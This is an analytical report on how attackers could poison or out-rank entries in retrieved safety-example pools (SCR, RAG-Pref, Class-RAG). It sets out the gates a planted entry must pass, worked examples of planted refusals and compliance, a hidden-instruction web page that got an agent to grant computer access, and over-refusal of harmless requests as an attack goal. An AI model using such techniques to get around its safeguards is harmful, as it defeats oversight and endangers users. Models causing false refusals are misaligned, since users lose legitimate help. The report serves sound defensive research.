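# Poisoning and Ranking Manipulation of the Example Pools That Keep AI Models Safe

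## How retrieved examples steer a model and where they can be attacked

A safety example pool is a stored collection of requests paired with responses, labels or rules. While the system is running, an AI safeguard retrieves the entries most similar to each new request and puts them in front of the model, which tends to behave the way those entries show. Developers can therefore patch the model's behaviour easily, by adding an entry instead of changing the model itself. Anyone else who can add entries or change which ones rank highest could also alter that behaviour. These two problems, corpus poisoning and ranking manipulation, affected web search engines long before language models. Corpus poisoning means adding entries to a searchable collection so that a system retrieves them and goes wrong. Ranking manipulation means raising an entry's position without making it more useful to the person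 searching.

### Demonstrations and in-context learning

A language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In a chat product, the prompt contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest request. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a prompt. The weights don't change after training, so a developer who wants different behaviour without retraining has to change the prompt.

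A demonstration is an example of a request and its response, placed in the prompt for the model to imitate or avoid. If a prompt contains three film reviews marked "good" or "bad" followed by an unmarked fourth, most models will mark the fourth, even without an instruction to do so. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

Models copy examples more literally when the examples are closer to the request. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) found that wrong labels hardly mattered when demonstrations were chosen at random, but hurt performance considerably when the demonstrations were those nearest to the test text. When one demonstration was identical to the test text but had the wrong label, GPT-J repeated that label 73.9% of the time and GPT-NeoX 81.7%. Both models are old and small, but this "copying effect" is a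 problem for any safeguard built on retrieval, because retrieval selects the nearest examples.

Newer models are still misled by false examples. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts with several worked examples of a false scientific rule, hinted that the rule was, for example, somebody's personal theory, and then asked a question with a known true answer. Among answers that matched either the true rule or the false one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the true rule 55.08% of the time, and five other models did so between 13.56% and 44.78% of the time. In untuned Qwen3 models, the examples had more effect than the sentence that stated the false rule. Removing the examples raised the rate of true-rule answers by about 30 points, while removing the sentence raised it by under 8.

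A clear written policy in the prompt only partly offsets bad examples, judging by *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), in which Mishra, Gupta and colleagues had models sort political texts. They retrieved the nearest examples, then reassigned the labels on them while leaving the texts and the correct written definitions in place. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.806 to 0.430. On sentences from party manifestos, it fell only from 0.570 to 0.543. The study tested systematic relabelling, which is more severe than one bad example among several good ones.

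*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that eight correct examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy from 69.5% to 79.3%. Inverted labels lowered accuracy but never got the model to swap the meanings of the labels. By contrast, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 followed mislabelled film reviews against its own knowledge. The label experiments alone are therefore not enough to predict whether a given model will follow a planted example.

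### Retrieval, step by step

A large pool does not fit into a prompt, so a component called the retriever has to pick. It scores every entry against the request and returns the best ones:

1. An encoder, itself a small neural network, turns the request into an embedding: a list of numbers that represents a text, such that texts with similar meaning lie close together. It has already done the same for every entry in the pool.
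2. The retriever computes a similarity score between the request's embedding and each entry's. A common choice is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. It keeps the *k* entries with the highest scores, the top-k, and discards the rest.
4. The system joins those entries to the request in one prompt.
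5. The model generates its response from that prompt.

Steps 1 to 3 can be written as R(q, D) = Top-k of {σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ))}, where q is the request, D the collection, E the encoder and σ the similarity function. This notation comes from *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences. Most systems of this kind retrieve documents so that the model can answer from facts it never saw in training. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and nearly all the research on attacks concerns it. A safety example pool works the same way but holds demonstrations or rules instead of documents.

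Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, first stated the idea of getting aligned behaviour this way. Han took Llama-2 13B before any of the training that makes a model follow instructions, and a dataset D of 9,716 user prompts, each with a response from GPT-3.5. For a new request p, a retriever fetched the examples R(p; D), about nine on average, and the model produced its response r after reading both:

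r ~ π(R(p; D), p)

π stands for the model with its weights unchanged, and ~ means that r is a random sample from the model's possible outputs. With GPT-4 as judge, the model without examples in its prompt beat text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, 11.4% of the time. With retrieved examples it won 78.4% of the time, slightly more than a model of the same size trained on about 9,000 examples (76.9%). With randomly picked examples it won 62.9% of the time, so most of the gain came from having any examples in the prompt, and the rest came from picking relevant ones.

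Two details of Han's design matter for security. The retriever compared the new request only with the stored prompts, so the responses were retrieved without being checked. The design also placed the most similar example last, right before the request.

Han also found the problem by accident. When asked for a brutal, sweary roast of the user, the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied enthusiastically. Of the five nearest examples, the first two paired a dubious prompt with a refusal, and the other three paired harmless prompts with ordinary answers. Han guessed that this mixture caused the inconsistency. No one had planted these examples, but if a chance mixture can tip a model either way, an attacker can arrange one deliberately.

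### How far examples replace training

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) later reported less encouraging results. It tested a fixed prompt of three polished examples on untuned models, which in most cases scored lower than their fine-tuned versions. The untuned GPT-4 scored 6.50 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, against 8.99 for the released GPT-4. Adding examples stopped helping after 10 to 30, and the models did badly on the second turn of a conversation. Performance also depended on matching questions with their answers. Shifting six correct answers by one position, so that each sat under the wrong question, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13.

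*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested safety, which Zhao and colleagues did not, and found that examples mattered more than the system prompt or the formatting. Without either of those, adding three examples raised the safety score of an untuned 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 from 2.12 to 4.17 out of 5, and that of the 70-billion version from 2.16 to 4.99.

Training still matters when a model has retrieved examples in its prompt. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, instruction-tuned models beat their untuned versions even though both had 32 retrieved examples. Accordingly, safeguards such as Safety Context Retrieval add their examples to the prompts of chat models that have already had such training. This report uses "retrieval-conditioned alignment" as a general term for safe behaviour that depends on which examples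 or rules the system retrieves into the prompt, as well as on training.

### Three conditions for an attack

A harmful entry has to pass three gates. It must get into the pool, it must rank in the top-k for the request in question, and the model must follow it. The last two come from Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, who called them the retrieval condition and the generation condition. As a product of probabilities:

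P(success) = P(enters) × P(ranks in top-k, once in) × P(model follows it, once ranked)

Zou and colleagues planted five texts per target question in a collection of 2,681,468 and got the answer they wanted for 97% of the questions. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the result the attacker wants, and each study defines that result for itself. The 97% assumes the planted texts have already passed the first gate, entry into the collection. If reviewers let them through one time in ten, an attacker who tries only once would succeed 9.7% of the time. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also assumes write access and does not examine whether real deployments grant it. *MIRAGE* (2025) measures the other two gates separately, counting how often a planted document reaches the top-k and how often the answer then carries the false claim. A defender needs both figures because improving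 the retriever does not make the model less likely to repeat false claims from the documents it receives.

A planted text must rank high in retrieval and then steer the model, and these two requirements can conflict. A text that only repeats the question will rank high but won't steer the model toward a false answer. Zou and colleagues solved this by building each planted text from two parts, one to match the question and one to carry the false answer. In a pool like Han's, each example is already divided this way into a stored request and a stored response. The retriever scores only the request, so the attacker can write the response to steer the model without lowering the example's rank.

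### What attackers control and what they want

Most published attacks begin at the write path, meaning any route by which new entries get into a pool, such as user reports, public uploads or an agent's own logs. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted 64 papers mainly about attacks. In 42 of them the attacker plants content before retrieval, and in 5 the attacker manipulates retrieval itself. Only 4 of 56 defence papers focus mainly on protecting the collection. The usual attacker can insert entries but cannot read or delete existing ones. Inserting entries does not require a break-in, since *DenialRAG* (2026) lists editors, indexers, third-party documents and internal contributors as ordinary sources of content. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) notes that FAISS, a widely used similarity-search library, does not record who owns an entry or who may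 write one, so the surrounding system has to do this.

An attacker who controls ranking signals does not need to add a new entry. If ranking depends on links, ratings or download counts, the attacker can inflate those numbers to raise an entry already in the collection. This does not work on a retriever that ranks by similarity alone, but the only ranking signal is then the entry's wording, which its author controls.

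Safety pools differ most from document collections in who controls the request. In the RAG papers, the attacker usually has to guess what someone else will ask. A person who wants a model to help with something forbidden writes their own request, and can match it to a planted entry or word it so that the relevant refusals aren't retrieved. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Yu and colleagues found retrieving examples helps against altered requests but may leave a system more exposed to attacks on the examples.

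An attacker who knows the retriever can more easily get a poisoned example ranked high enough to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues define a black-box attacker strictly, as one who can neither inspect the retriever nor query it; other definitions allow queries. A white-box attacker has the retriever's parameters and can use them to compute which wording scores highest, producing an optimised adversarial passage. White-box access is plausible because many systems use public retrievers. NVIDIA's ChatRTX, one of Zou and colleagues' examples, shipped with one that anybody could download. The hardest attacker to defend against is the adaptive attacker, who also knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

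An attacker can have two goals. One is unsafe compliance, where the model helps with a request it should refuse. The other is refusal of harmless requests, which raises the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Xu and colleagues class these as attacks on integrity and availability, respectively. Refusal attacks get less attention and may be easier to slip past a reviewer, since an entry that shows a model declining a request looks responsible. Either goal can concern one known request or a whole topic. Of the 64 attack papers, 31 address whole topics, compared with 2 of the 56 defence papers.

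### One entry among 50,000

Suppose a coding assistant has a pool of 50,000 entries and fetches the top 4. A user asks how to kill a child process, which is a routine thing to do to a running program. The pool holds genuine examples of similar questions with helpful answers. An attacker adds one entry in which a similar question meets a refusal. The scores are invented:

| Entry | Response it shows | Similarity | Rank before | Rank after |
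|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Refuses | 0.88 | – | 1 |
| A | Answers | 0.84 | 1 | 2 |
| B | Answers | 0.81 | 2 | 3 |
| C | Answers | 0.79 | 3 | 4 |
| D | Answers | 0.74 | 4 | 5 (dropped) |

The other 49,996 entries all score below 0.74, so the model never sees them. The planted entry makes up 0.002% of the pool but a quarter of the examples the model sees. To be retrieved, it only had to beat 0.74, the score of the weakest entry in the top 4. Doubling the pool with examples about tax law or cookery would not change that threshold. On a topic with few genuine examples, the threshold might be 0.5, and almost any entry on the subject would exceed it. The same arithmetic applies to an attack for unsafe compliance, where the responses are swapped so that the genuine entries refuse a dangerous request and the planted one complies.

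Whether one entry in four is enough depends on how the model combines them. A majority vote would be three to one for answering. Mishra and colleagues found that voting among the nearest examples, without a language model, recovered 74–93% of the improvement from retrieval on two of their three tasks. If models behave roughly like that, a single planted entry would be outvoted. The copying effect favors the planted entry, because it is the closest match and, in Han's layout, would sit directly before the request. Safety training may also affect the result, though *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which hundreds of harmful demonstrations overcame it. An attacker who does not want to rely on copying can plant three entries that each score above 0.81. A would then be the only genuine entry retrieved, and the vote would be three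 to one for refusing.

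## Three safeguards that fetch their examples at run time

The coding assistant in that example is invented, but developers have built similar safeguards. Safety Context Retrieval (SCR) puts examples of refusals into a chat model's prompt. RAG-Pref protects agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, by showing them examples to follow and examples to avoid. Class-RAG, an older system from Meta, uses labelled examples to decide whether a request is safe. All three papers report large safety gains from their example pools. None of them tests the effect of planting hostile entries in the pool, and no later study appears to have done so either.

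### Why developers choose pools over retraining

The main attraction is fast updates. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a change to its library takes effect within minutes to hours, depending on how fast the system indexes new entries. Retraining a classifier typically takes several days to weeks. The difference matters when someone is already using a new jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safety training.

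Pools are also quick to set up. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026) reports that preparing the pool for a 14-billion-parameter model took about six seconds, while training the model on the same examples took 13.3 hours. Retrieval does slow the model at run time, because it has more text to read. The test run took 1.8 hours with retrieval and 1.4 without. SCR adds more overhead. On a set of exam questions, it raised running time from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds and nearly doubled the memory needed, mostly because its retriever is a 7-billion-parameter model.

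Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, add that repeated retraining can make a model lose abilities, and that a company with several models would have to retrain each of them. A single pool of examples can serve all of the models. Meta's team instead wanted one classifier with several libraries, because different countries and products need different rules and people disagree about borderline cases.

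Retraining does not avoid the poisoning problem. Under a scheme called Rapid Response, developers generate variants of each newly observed jailbreak and retrain a classifier on them. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that poisoning 1% of the training data could make such a classifier block up to 100% of a targeted group of harmless requests, or miss up to 96% of harmful ones. A bad pool entry is at least easy to delete once somebody finds it. *SafetyMem* (Wang, 2026) describes another stored memory that lets a model adapt to new attacks without retraining.

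### Safety Context Retrieval

A simpler method, in-context defence, puts the same few example refusals into every prompt. It works poorly against attacks that look different from those examples. One such attack, Skeleton Key, describes a research setting in which the model may answer anything as long as it adds a warning. Fixed refusals lowered Skeleton Key's average success rate only from 53.4% to about 41%. Refusals written for ReNeLLM, an attack that hides a harmful request inside a task such as completing code, did no better, leaving the rate at 42.5%.

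SCR therefore picks its refusals to suit each request. Its algorithm has two stages:

1. **Build the pool.** Take *N* plainly worded harmful requests. For each request *p*, get a refusal F(p) from a trusted model F, and store the pair (p, F(p)). Chen and colleagues used 50,000 harmful prompts and refusals from a public dataset, WildJailbreak.
2. **Run and update it.** When someone identifies a new attack *a*, which turns a plain request *p* into a disguised one a(p), disguise a batch of harmful requests in that way and store the pairs (a(p), F(p)). Meanwhile, for every user request *q*, fetch the *K* nearest entries c₁ to c_K and have the chat model respond to (c₁, …, c_K, q). *K* is normally 4.

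In the second kind of entry, the stored request is disguised, but the trusted model is given only the plain version, which most safety-trained models refuse without difficulty. So developers can collect correct refusals for a disguise that none of their models can see through. As in Han's system, the retriever compares only the requests.

Chen and colleagues tested SCR on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. These are the average attack success rates, in percent:

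| Attack | How it works | No defence | Fixed refusals | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG-T | Adds a computer-generated string of odd characters | 34.9 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| ICA | Adds 50 examples of harmful compliance | 45.4 | 20.3 | 7.4 |
| PAIR | Another model keeps rewriting the request | 33.3 | 21.5 | 15.9 |
| TAP | As PAIR, exploring several rewrites at once | 29.8 | 17.9 | 10.1 |
| Translation | Puts the request into Marathi | 13.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
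| Skeleton Key | Claims a research setting | 53.4 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in another task | 58.3 | 20.3 | 9.7 |

The column for fixed refusals shows roughly how much retrieval contributes. Against ReNeLLM, SCR cut the success rate by 48.6 percentage points, but fixed refusals alone cut it by 38.0, so the pool added 10.6. Against Skeleton Key, the pool accounted for more of the reduction, 20.4 points out of 33.0. ICA also works by example, and it is reassuring that four retrieved refusals did so well against 50 harmful demonstrations.

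Before the tests in the last three rows, Chen and colleagues added 100 examples of each attack to the pool. The 9.7% therefore applies to attacks that developers have already noticed and added to the pool, and is little guide to how SCR would handle a new one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SCR may struggle with attacks unlike anything in its pool. The 9.7% is also somewhat uncertain, because a second set of results for the same four-example setup has higher figures for Qwen and Mistral and works out at 12.0%. Some individual results are worse than the average. Skeleton Key still worked on Qwen 32.6% of the time, down from 42.9% with no defence. With three examples instead of four, it worked 43.9% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence.

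A bigger gap is that Chen and colleagues don't report how often SCR refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They found that it leaves scores on programming, school mathematics and exam questions roughly unchanged, but those questions look nothing like the harmful requests in the pool. A question about killing a child process resembles them, and SCR would put four refusals in front of it, since the pool contains nothing else. False refusals are a concern because Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, a safety memory tested against poisoning, found that earlier memory-based guards refused 28–53% of harmless agent tasks.

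### How few entries it takes

Chen and colleagues also tested how many examples of a new attack the pool needs before the retriever reliably finds them. They varied the pool's size from 500 to 50,000 entries, added a few examples of one attack, and measured what share of the four retrieved entries came from that attack. For ReNeLLM and Skeleton Key, the share was close to 100% once the pool contained 8 to 16 examples of the attack; 16 examples make up 0.03% of a 50,000-entry pool.

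As in the child-process example, retrieval depends on the score to beat, not the size of the pool. That score is low here because prompts made by one jailbreak method tend to share an unusual layout, which is absent from a pool of plainly worded requests. The translation attack fits this explanation, since retrieval was less accurate for it and the pool already held some multilingual prompts that could compete for the four places.

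The same feature that helps a defender patch a model in an afternoon could also help an attacker who plants a few entries, though this is an inference that Chen and colleagues did not test. A dozen or so entries in a distinctive style might be enough to fill all four places whenever the attacker writes a request in that style. Developers could later add 100 genuine refusals in the same style to compete with the planted entries for those places, but they would first have to notice the problem.

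Retrieval is only one of the three gates, and SCR's normal write path makes the others harder to pass. Somebody who reports a new attack supplies the disguised request, while the trusted model writes the response. To plant an example of compliance, an attacker would need either direct access to the pool or a mistake by the trusted model. Chen and colleagues want "minimal human auditing" of those responses, so a mistake might go unnoticed. The example would still have to overcome the target model's safety training and the instruction in its prompt to answer ethically.

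Causing refusals looks easier. SCR automatically pairs every disguised request it accepts with a refusal, so an attacker only has to get the developers to accept a "new attack" that resembles ordinary use. Genuine attacks may already cause refusals of ordinary requests. One of the ReNeLLM examples printed in the paper asks for more detail in a LaTeX table, a common format for scientific documents, and the stored response declines. A scientist's harmless request to fill in a table might well retrieve four entries like that one.

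### RAG-Pref

Halloran's system deals with attacks that do not look like attacks, in agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Halloran cites earlier work in which Llama-3 models refused requests for remote access that contained words like "hack" or "backdoor", but completed the same requests without those words. Halloran calls the reworded requests falsely benign attacks.

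To build a set of attack requests, Halloran had GPT-4o turn the feasible entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities into friendly requests for file operations. Of the 1,150 results, 1,035 went into the pool and 115 into the test. Claude wrote another 1,035 harmless requests for the pool. Each request comes with a preferred response and a dispreferred one. For an attack, these are a refusal and the harmful series of tool calls. For a harmless request, they are a response that uses the right tool and one that uses its opposite, such as writing to a file that the user wanted to read.

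At run time RAG-Pref does the following:

1. It computes the embedding of the request *x*.
2. It ranks all preferred responses by their distance from *x* and keeps the nearest *k*, written Zʷ.
3. It does the same with the dispreferred responses and keeps Zˡ.
4. It writes an instruction telling the model to follow the examples in Zʷ and avoid those in Zˡ.
5. The model generates its response *y* from π(y | x, Zʷ ≻ Zˡ), where ≻ means "is preferred to".

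This changes an attacker's task in two ways that Halloran does not examine. First, as the algorithm is written, the retriever scores the stored responses, whereas SCR scores the stored requests, so an attacker has to write a single passage that both ranks highly and steers the model. Second, because each collection has its own *k* places, planting many entries in one cannot push out entries from the other. However, filing an entry in the wrong collection reverses its effect, so a good refusal placed among the dispreferred responses steers the model away from refusing.

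#### What the bad examples add

Halloran calls the extra benefit of dispreferred examples contrastive information. The definition uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With X for the request and Y for the response, ordinary retrieval of good examples provides I(Y; Zʷ | X). Adding the bad examples gives

I(Y; Zʷ, Zˡ | X) = I(Y; Zʷ | X) + I(Y; Zˡ | X, Zʷ)

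The last term, the contrastive information, is a mutual information, which is never negative, so the bad examples cannot lower the total. Halloran also proves that the term is positive if the good and bad examples come from different distributions and the model reacts to what is in its prompt.

The theorem shows that bad examples change what the model writes, but not that they make it safer. A poisoned example that changes the response would also satisfy the theorem. Halloran estimated that bad examples account for between 0.07% and 0.68% of the total effect on two general conversation tests. The paper attributes these low figures to the good and bad responses in that dataset being very similar. It gives no such estimate for the attack requests, so the practical evidence for RAG-Pref is its refusal rates.

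#### Refusal with and without the pool

Those rates are impressive for some models. Halloran compared RAG-Pref with two ways of training on the same examples: direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the better response of a pair, and a safety variant called SafeDPO. The table gives the share of attack requests refused, averaged over ten responses to each, with the better of the two training methods in each case:

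| Model | Unchanged | Training only | RAG-Pref only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

No model scored above 0.47 with training alone. Retrieved examples alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.35 to 0.95. Training barely improved the two DeepSeek models, so nearly all of their resistance to these attacks comes from the example pool. Anyone who controls the pool therefore controls most of the protection the safeguard adds.

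RAG-Pref helped the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, much less. It raised the model's refusal rate only from 0.15 to 0.28. SafeDPO training raised the rate more, as did OPAD, a rival method that adjusts word probabilities during generation and reached 0.59. When RAG-Pref was added after SafeDPO training, the model's refusal rate was 0.88. Halloran describes the retrieved examples as a reminder of what a model learned in training, which would explain why a small model needs the training first. This explanation fits the DeepSeek models less well, since they had apparently learned very little that the examples could remind them of.

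Plain retrieval, which supplies only preferred examples, lowered refusal on two models, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. *MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025), the first version of this work, filled the plain-retrieval pool with harmless requests only. A disguised attack would then retrieve examples of an agent helpfully using its tools, and the model might do the same. Halloran links the drop to a wider finding that retrieval can reduce a model's safety. True and well-meant entries can do damage if the pool lacks matching refusals, so an attacker who could delete or outrank the refusals would not have to write anything harmful.

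Halloran argues that average refusal rates "drastically oversell security". An attacker can repeat a request, so an agent that refuses nine times out of ten can still hand over access. When Halloran's first version counted only the attacks that a model refused all ten times, Llama-3.1-8B with RAG-Pref scored 73.4%, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B fell from an average of 64.3% to 19.3%. Unfortunately, the 2026 version reports averages.

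The same 2025 paper reports that all models accepted nearly all the harmless test requests. This is weak evidence, because Halloran chose the automatic judge partly because it counted every response to those same requests as an acceptance. Claude also wrote the harmless requests as useful everyday tasks, without trying to make them resemble attacks. It is still unknown how often RAG-Pref refuses legitimate requests that resemble attacks.

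Halloran leaves adaptive attacks to future work. Such attacks would require little inside information, because the attack examples and harmless examples are public. Anyone targeting a system built from the published set could run the retriever themselves and see which examples a given wording brings up. Halloran does not list planted entries as future work, despite having demonstrated a related danger in 2025. In that experiment, a web page with a recipe also carried hidden instructions for agents. A user asked Claude Desktop to store the page in a searchable collection and later asked about a certain topic. The agent then found the instructions and gave the attacker access to the computer. The collection held documents rather than safety examples, but the experiment shows how little an attacker may need to do to get text into an agent's pool.

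### Class-RAG

Meta's Class-RAG came out in 2024, which is old for this field. It is still useful because its developers, unlike the other two teams, deliberately corrupted the library.

The system classifies requests as "safe" or "unsafe". In these tests, the requests were mainly prompts for image generators. It keeps a library of 3,484 safe prompts and another of 3,566 unsafe prompts. Meta's team built them by grouping the training prompts on each subject into clusters and keeping the most central prompt in each cluster. Every entry has a label and a short explanation written by Llama-3-70B. For a new request, the retriever fetches the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, and a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B reads all four before classifying the request.

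SCR and RAG-Pref can work with an off-the-shelf model, but Class-RAG's model was trained specifically to use retrieved examples. Each training prompt came with four retrieved examples and reasoning that cited them. This presumably makes the classifier follow its library more closely, even when the examples in it are bad.

How much the library contributes depends on how familiar the requests are. Chen and colleagues at Meta measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve, which equals 1 when a classifier scores every unsafe prompt above every safe one. Class-RAG scored 1.000 on ordinary test prompts from the dataset it was trained on, but so did a Llama-3-8B classifier with no library. On I2P++, a dataset it had not seen, Class-RAG scored only 0.229. That score rose to 0.791 when the team added 1,691 examples to the library from two outside datasets, including I2P++, without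 changing the model's weights.

The score on I2P++, averaged over prompts with and without disguises such as typos and odd spacing, rose from 0.235 to 0.677, and the first 212 added entries accounted for about 60% of that rise. The classifier scored 0.303 with no examples in the prompt, so the original library, whose contents had little to do with these prompts, made it perform worse. However, the unsafe half of I2P++ comes from one collection of image prompts and the safe half from photo captions, so a retriever could tell them apart by style alone. Safe and unsafe requests in real use do not differ so clearly in style.

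Some entries in the library were wrong even though no attacker had tampered with them. In one set of retrieved examples printed in the paper, a sentence about a surgeon's "steady hand" guiding a scalpel is labeled unsafe because it might encourage self-harm, while nearly the same sentence with a "confident hand" is labeled safe. Another entry, which describes an old man telling tales of his youth, is labeled "unsafe", and its explanation reads "fail to query metagen", evidently an error message that the software saved by mistake. Anyone who had read that entry would have removed it. If such mistakes survive in a library of about 7,000 entries, a carefully written malicious entry has a fair chance of surviving too.

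### Reversing every label

To test whether the classifier follows its library, Meta's team changed every "safe" label in it to "unsafe" and vice versa, removed the explanations, and reran the ordinary test.

| True nature of the prompt | Verdict changed to | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 99.49% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 12.29% |

With the reversed library, the classifier blocked almost every harmless prompt yet still caught most of the harmful ones. The team attributes the difference to the safety training of Llama 3, which they say had memorised unsafe content and learned to avoid harmful responses. If so, the library can easily make the model more cautious, but has to overcome its safety training to make it less cautious. This explanation is plausible but remains a guess, because the team did not repeat the test on a model without safety training. The classifier's own training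 may also have taught it to lean towards "unsafe" when the evidence conflicts.

Meta's team treats the 12.29% as a shortcoming and plans to make the classifier follow safe examples more closely. That change would bring security risks as well as benefits. The model's resistance to changing its verdict on harmful prompts is what stopped a completely corrupted library from letting most of them through. If other safeguards behave the same way, planting entries to cause refusals will be much easier than planting entries to cause unsafe compliance. A rate of 12.29% is still far too high where a single dangerous answer matters, because an attacker can try several requests and use whichever one gets through.

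The test is an extreme model of a real attack, though. An attacker would need to change the labels on all 7,050 entries, and someone with that much access could switch the classifier off. The attack would also be easy to notice, since the classifier would block nearly every harmless user within minutes. Most importantly, the reversal meant that all four retrieved examples had the wrong label. An attacker who can only insert entries has to compete with genuine ones, and Class-RAG's separate libraries limit the effect. Prompts planted with the label "safe" can replace the two safe examples, but the model still receives two unsafe examples.

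*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a more realistic experiment, using a detector that compares network traffic with a collection of 2,000 labelled descriptions. The attacker copies descriptions of real attacks, changes their labels to "benign" and adds the copies to the collection, where they rank just as high as the originals. When the detector retrieved five descriptions at a time, one or two such copies did not affect its overall accuracy, which the paper attributes to clean neighbours diluting a single bad one. This is encouraging for any safeguard that retrieves several examples, but two copies can only be close to a small part of the traffic. Overall accuracy would hardly move even if the detector got every one of those cases wrong, and an attacker with one particular request in mind cares only about those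 cases.

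## What safe and unsafe examples do to a trained model

A planted entry that gets into a pool and ranks in the top four still has to change what the model does, and safety training makes that harder. Anil and colleagues showed in 2024 that hundreds of harmful examples in one prompt can overcome that training, but a safeguard that retrieves four entries limits an attacker to four. The best evidence on what a few entries can do comes from experiments with ordinary documents and with conversations that mix harmful and harmless examples.

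### Retrieval without an attacker

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, measured how retrieval affects a model's safety when nobody has tampered with the collection. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first alone and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia and an instruction to answer only from them. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each response was unsafe.

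Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, mostly for the worse. The share of Llama-3-8B's responses that were unsafe rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Its unsafe responses fell in 7 of 16 risk categories without retrieval and in all 16 with it.

The obvious suspect is Wikipedia itself, which does contain some dangerous information. An and colleagues therefore had two models check the retrieved paragraphs, and counted a set of five as unsafe if both models objected to at least one paragraph in it. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. These are the rates of unsafe responses, in percent, for some of the models:

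| Model | No retrieval | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B-V0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

Safe documents accounted for 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses. The last column probably exaggerates the effect of unsafe documents, because most of the unsafe sets were about malware, so the questions differed as well as the documents.

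An and colleagues looked at three possible causes: the model's own safety, the documents, and the model's skill at using documents. Models that were safer without retrieval mostly stayed safer with it. Gemma-7B was the exception, but its good result is misleading because it often failed to use what it had retrieved. Given harmless questions and paragraphs that contained the answers, it got only 42.5% right and refused 22.2%.

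The team read some of the failures and found two ways in which safe documents led to unsafe answers. Sometimes the model used harmless facts for a harmful purpose, for example by turning a text about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. It also sometimes added dangerous knowledge of its own, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The team suspects that safety training doesn't carry over to summarising sources because the task is too unlike the situations in that training. This is plausible, but the instruction changed along with the documents, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the unsafe answers.

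Later experiments suggest that the topic of the documents affects how harmful a model's answers are. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave eight open models web pages to read and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. The average was 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with an off-topic page and 2.66 with a relevant one. Even relevant pages that argued against the harmful act raised it to 2.25. Such pages raised the score by less than 0.1 on GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 on two Gemini models.

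The effect of safe documents is less consistent in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026). Documents on the right topic but without the answer clearly increased harmful responses in only one of five models, Qwen-2.5-7B. Part of the disagreement may come from how An and colleagues defined "safe", since they counted a document as unsafe only if both of their judges objected. Such judges miss many harmful documents. When Nawal and colleagues ran a newer version of Llama Guard on pages that directly enabled a harmful act, it flagged only 39.4% of them. Some of the Wikipedia paragraphs labelled "safe" may therefore have contained information useful to a criminal.

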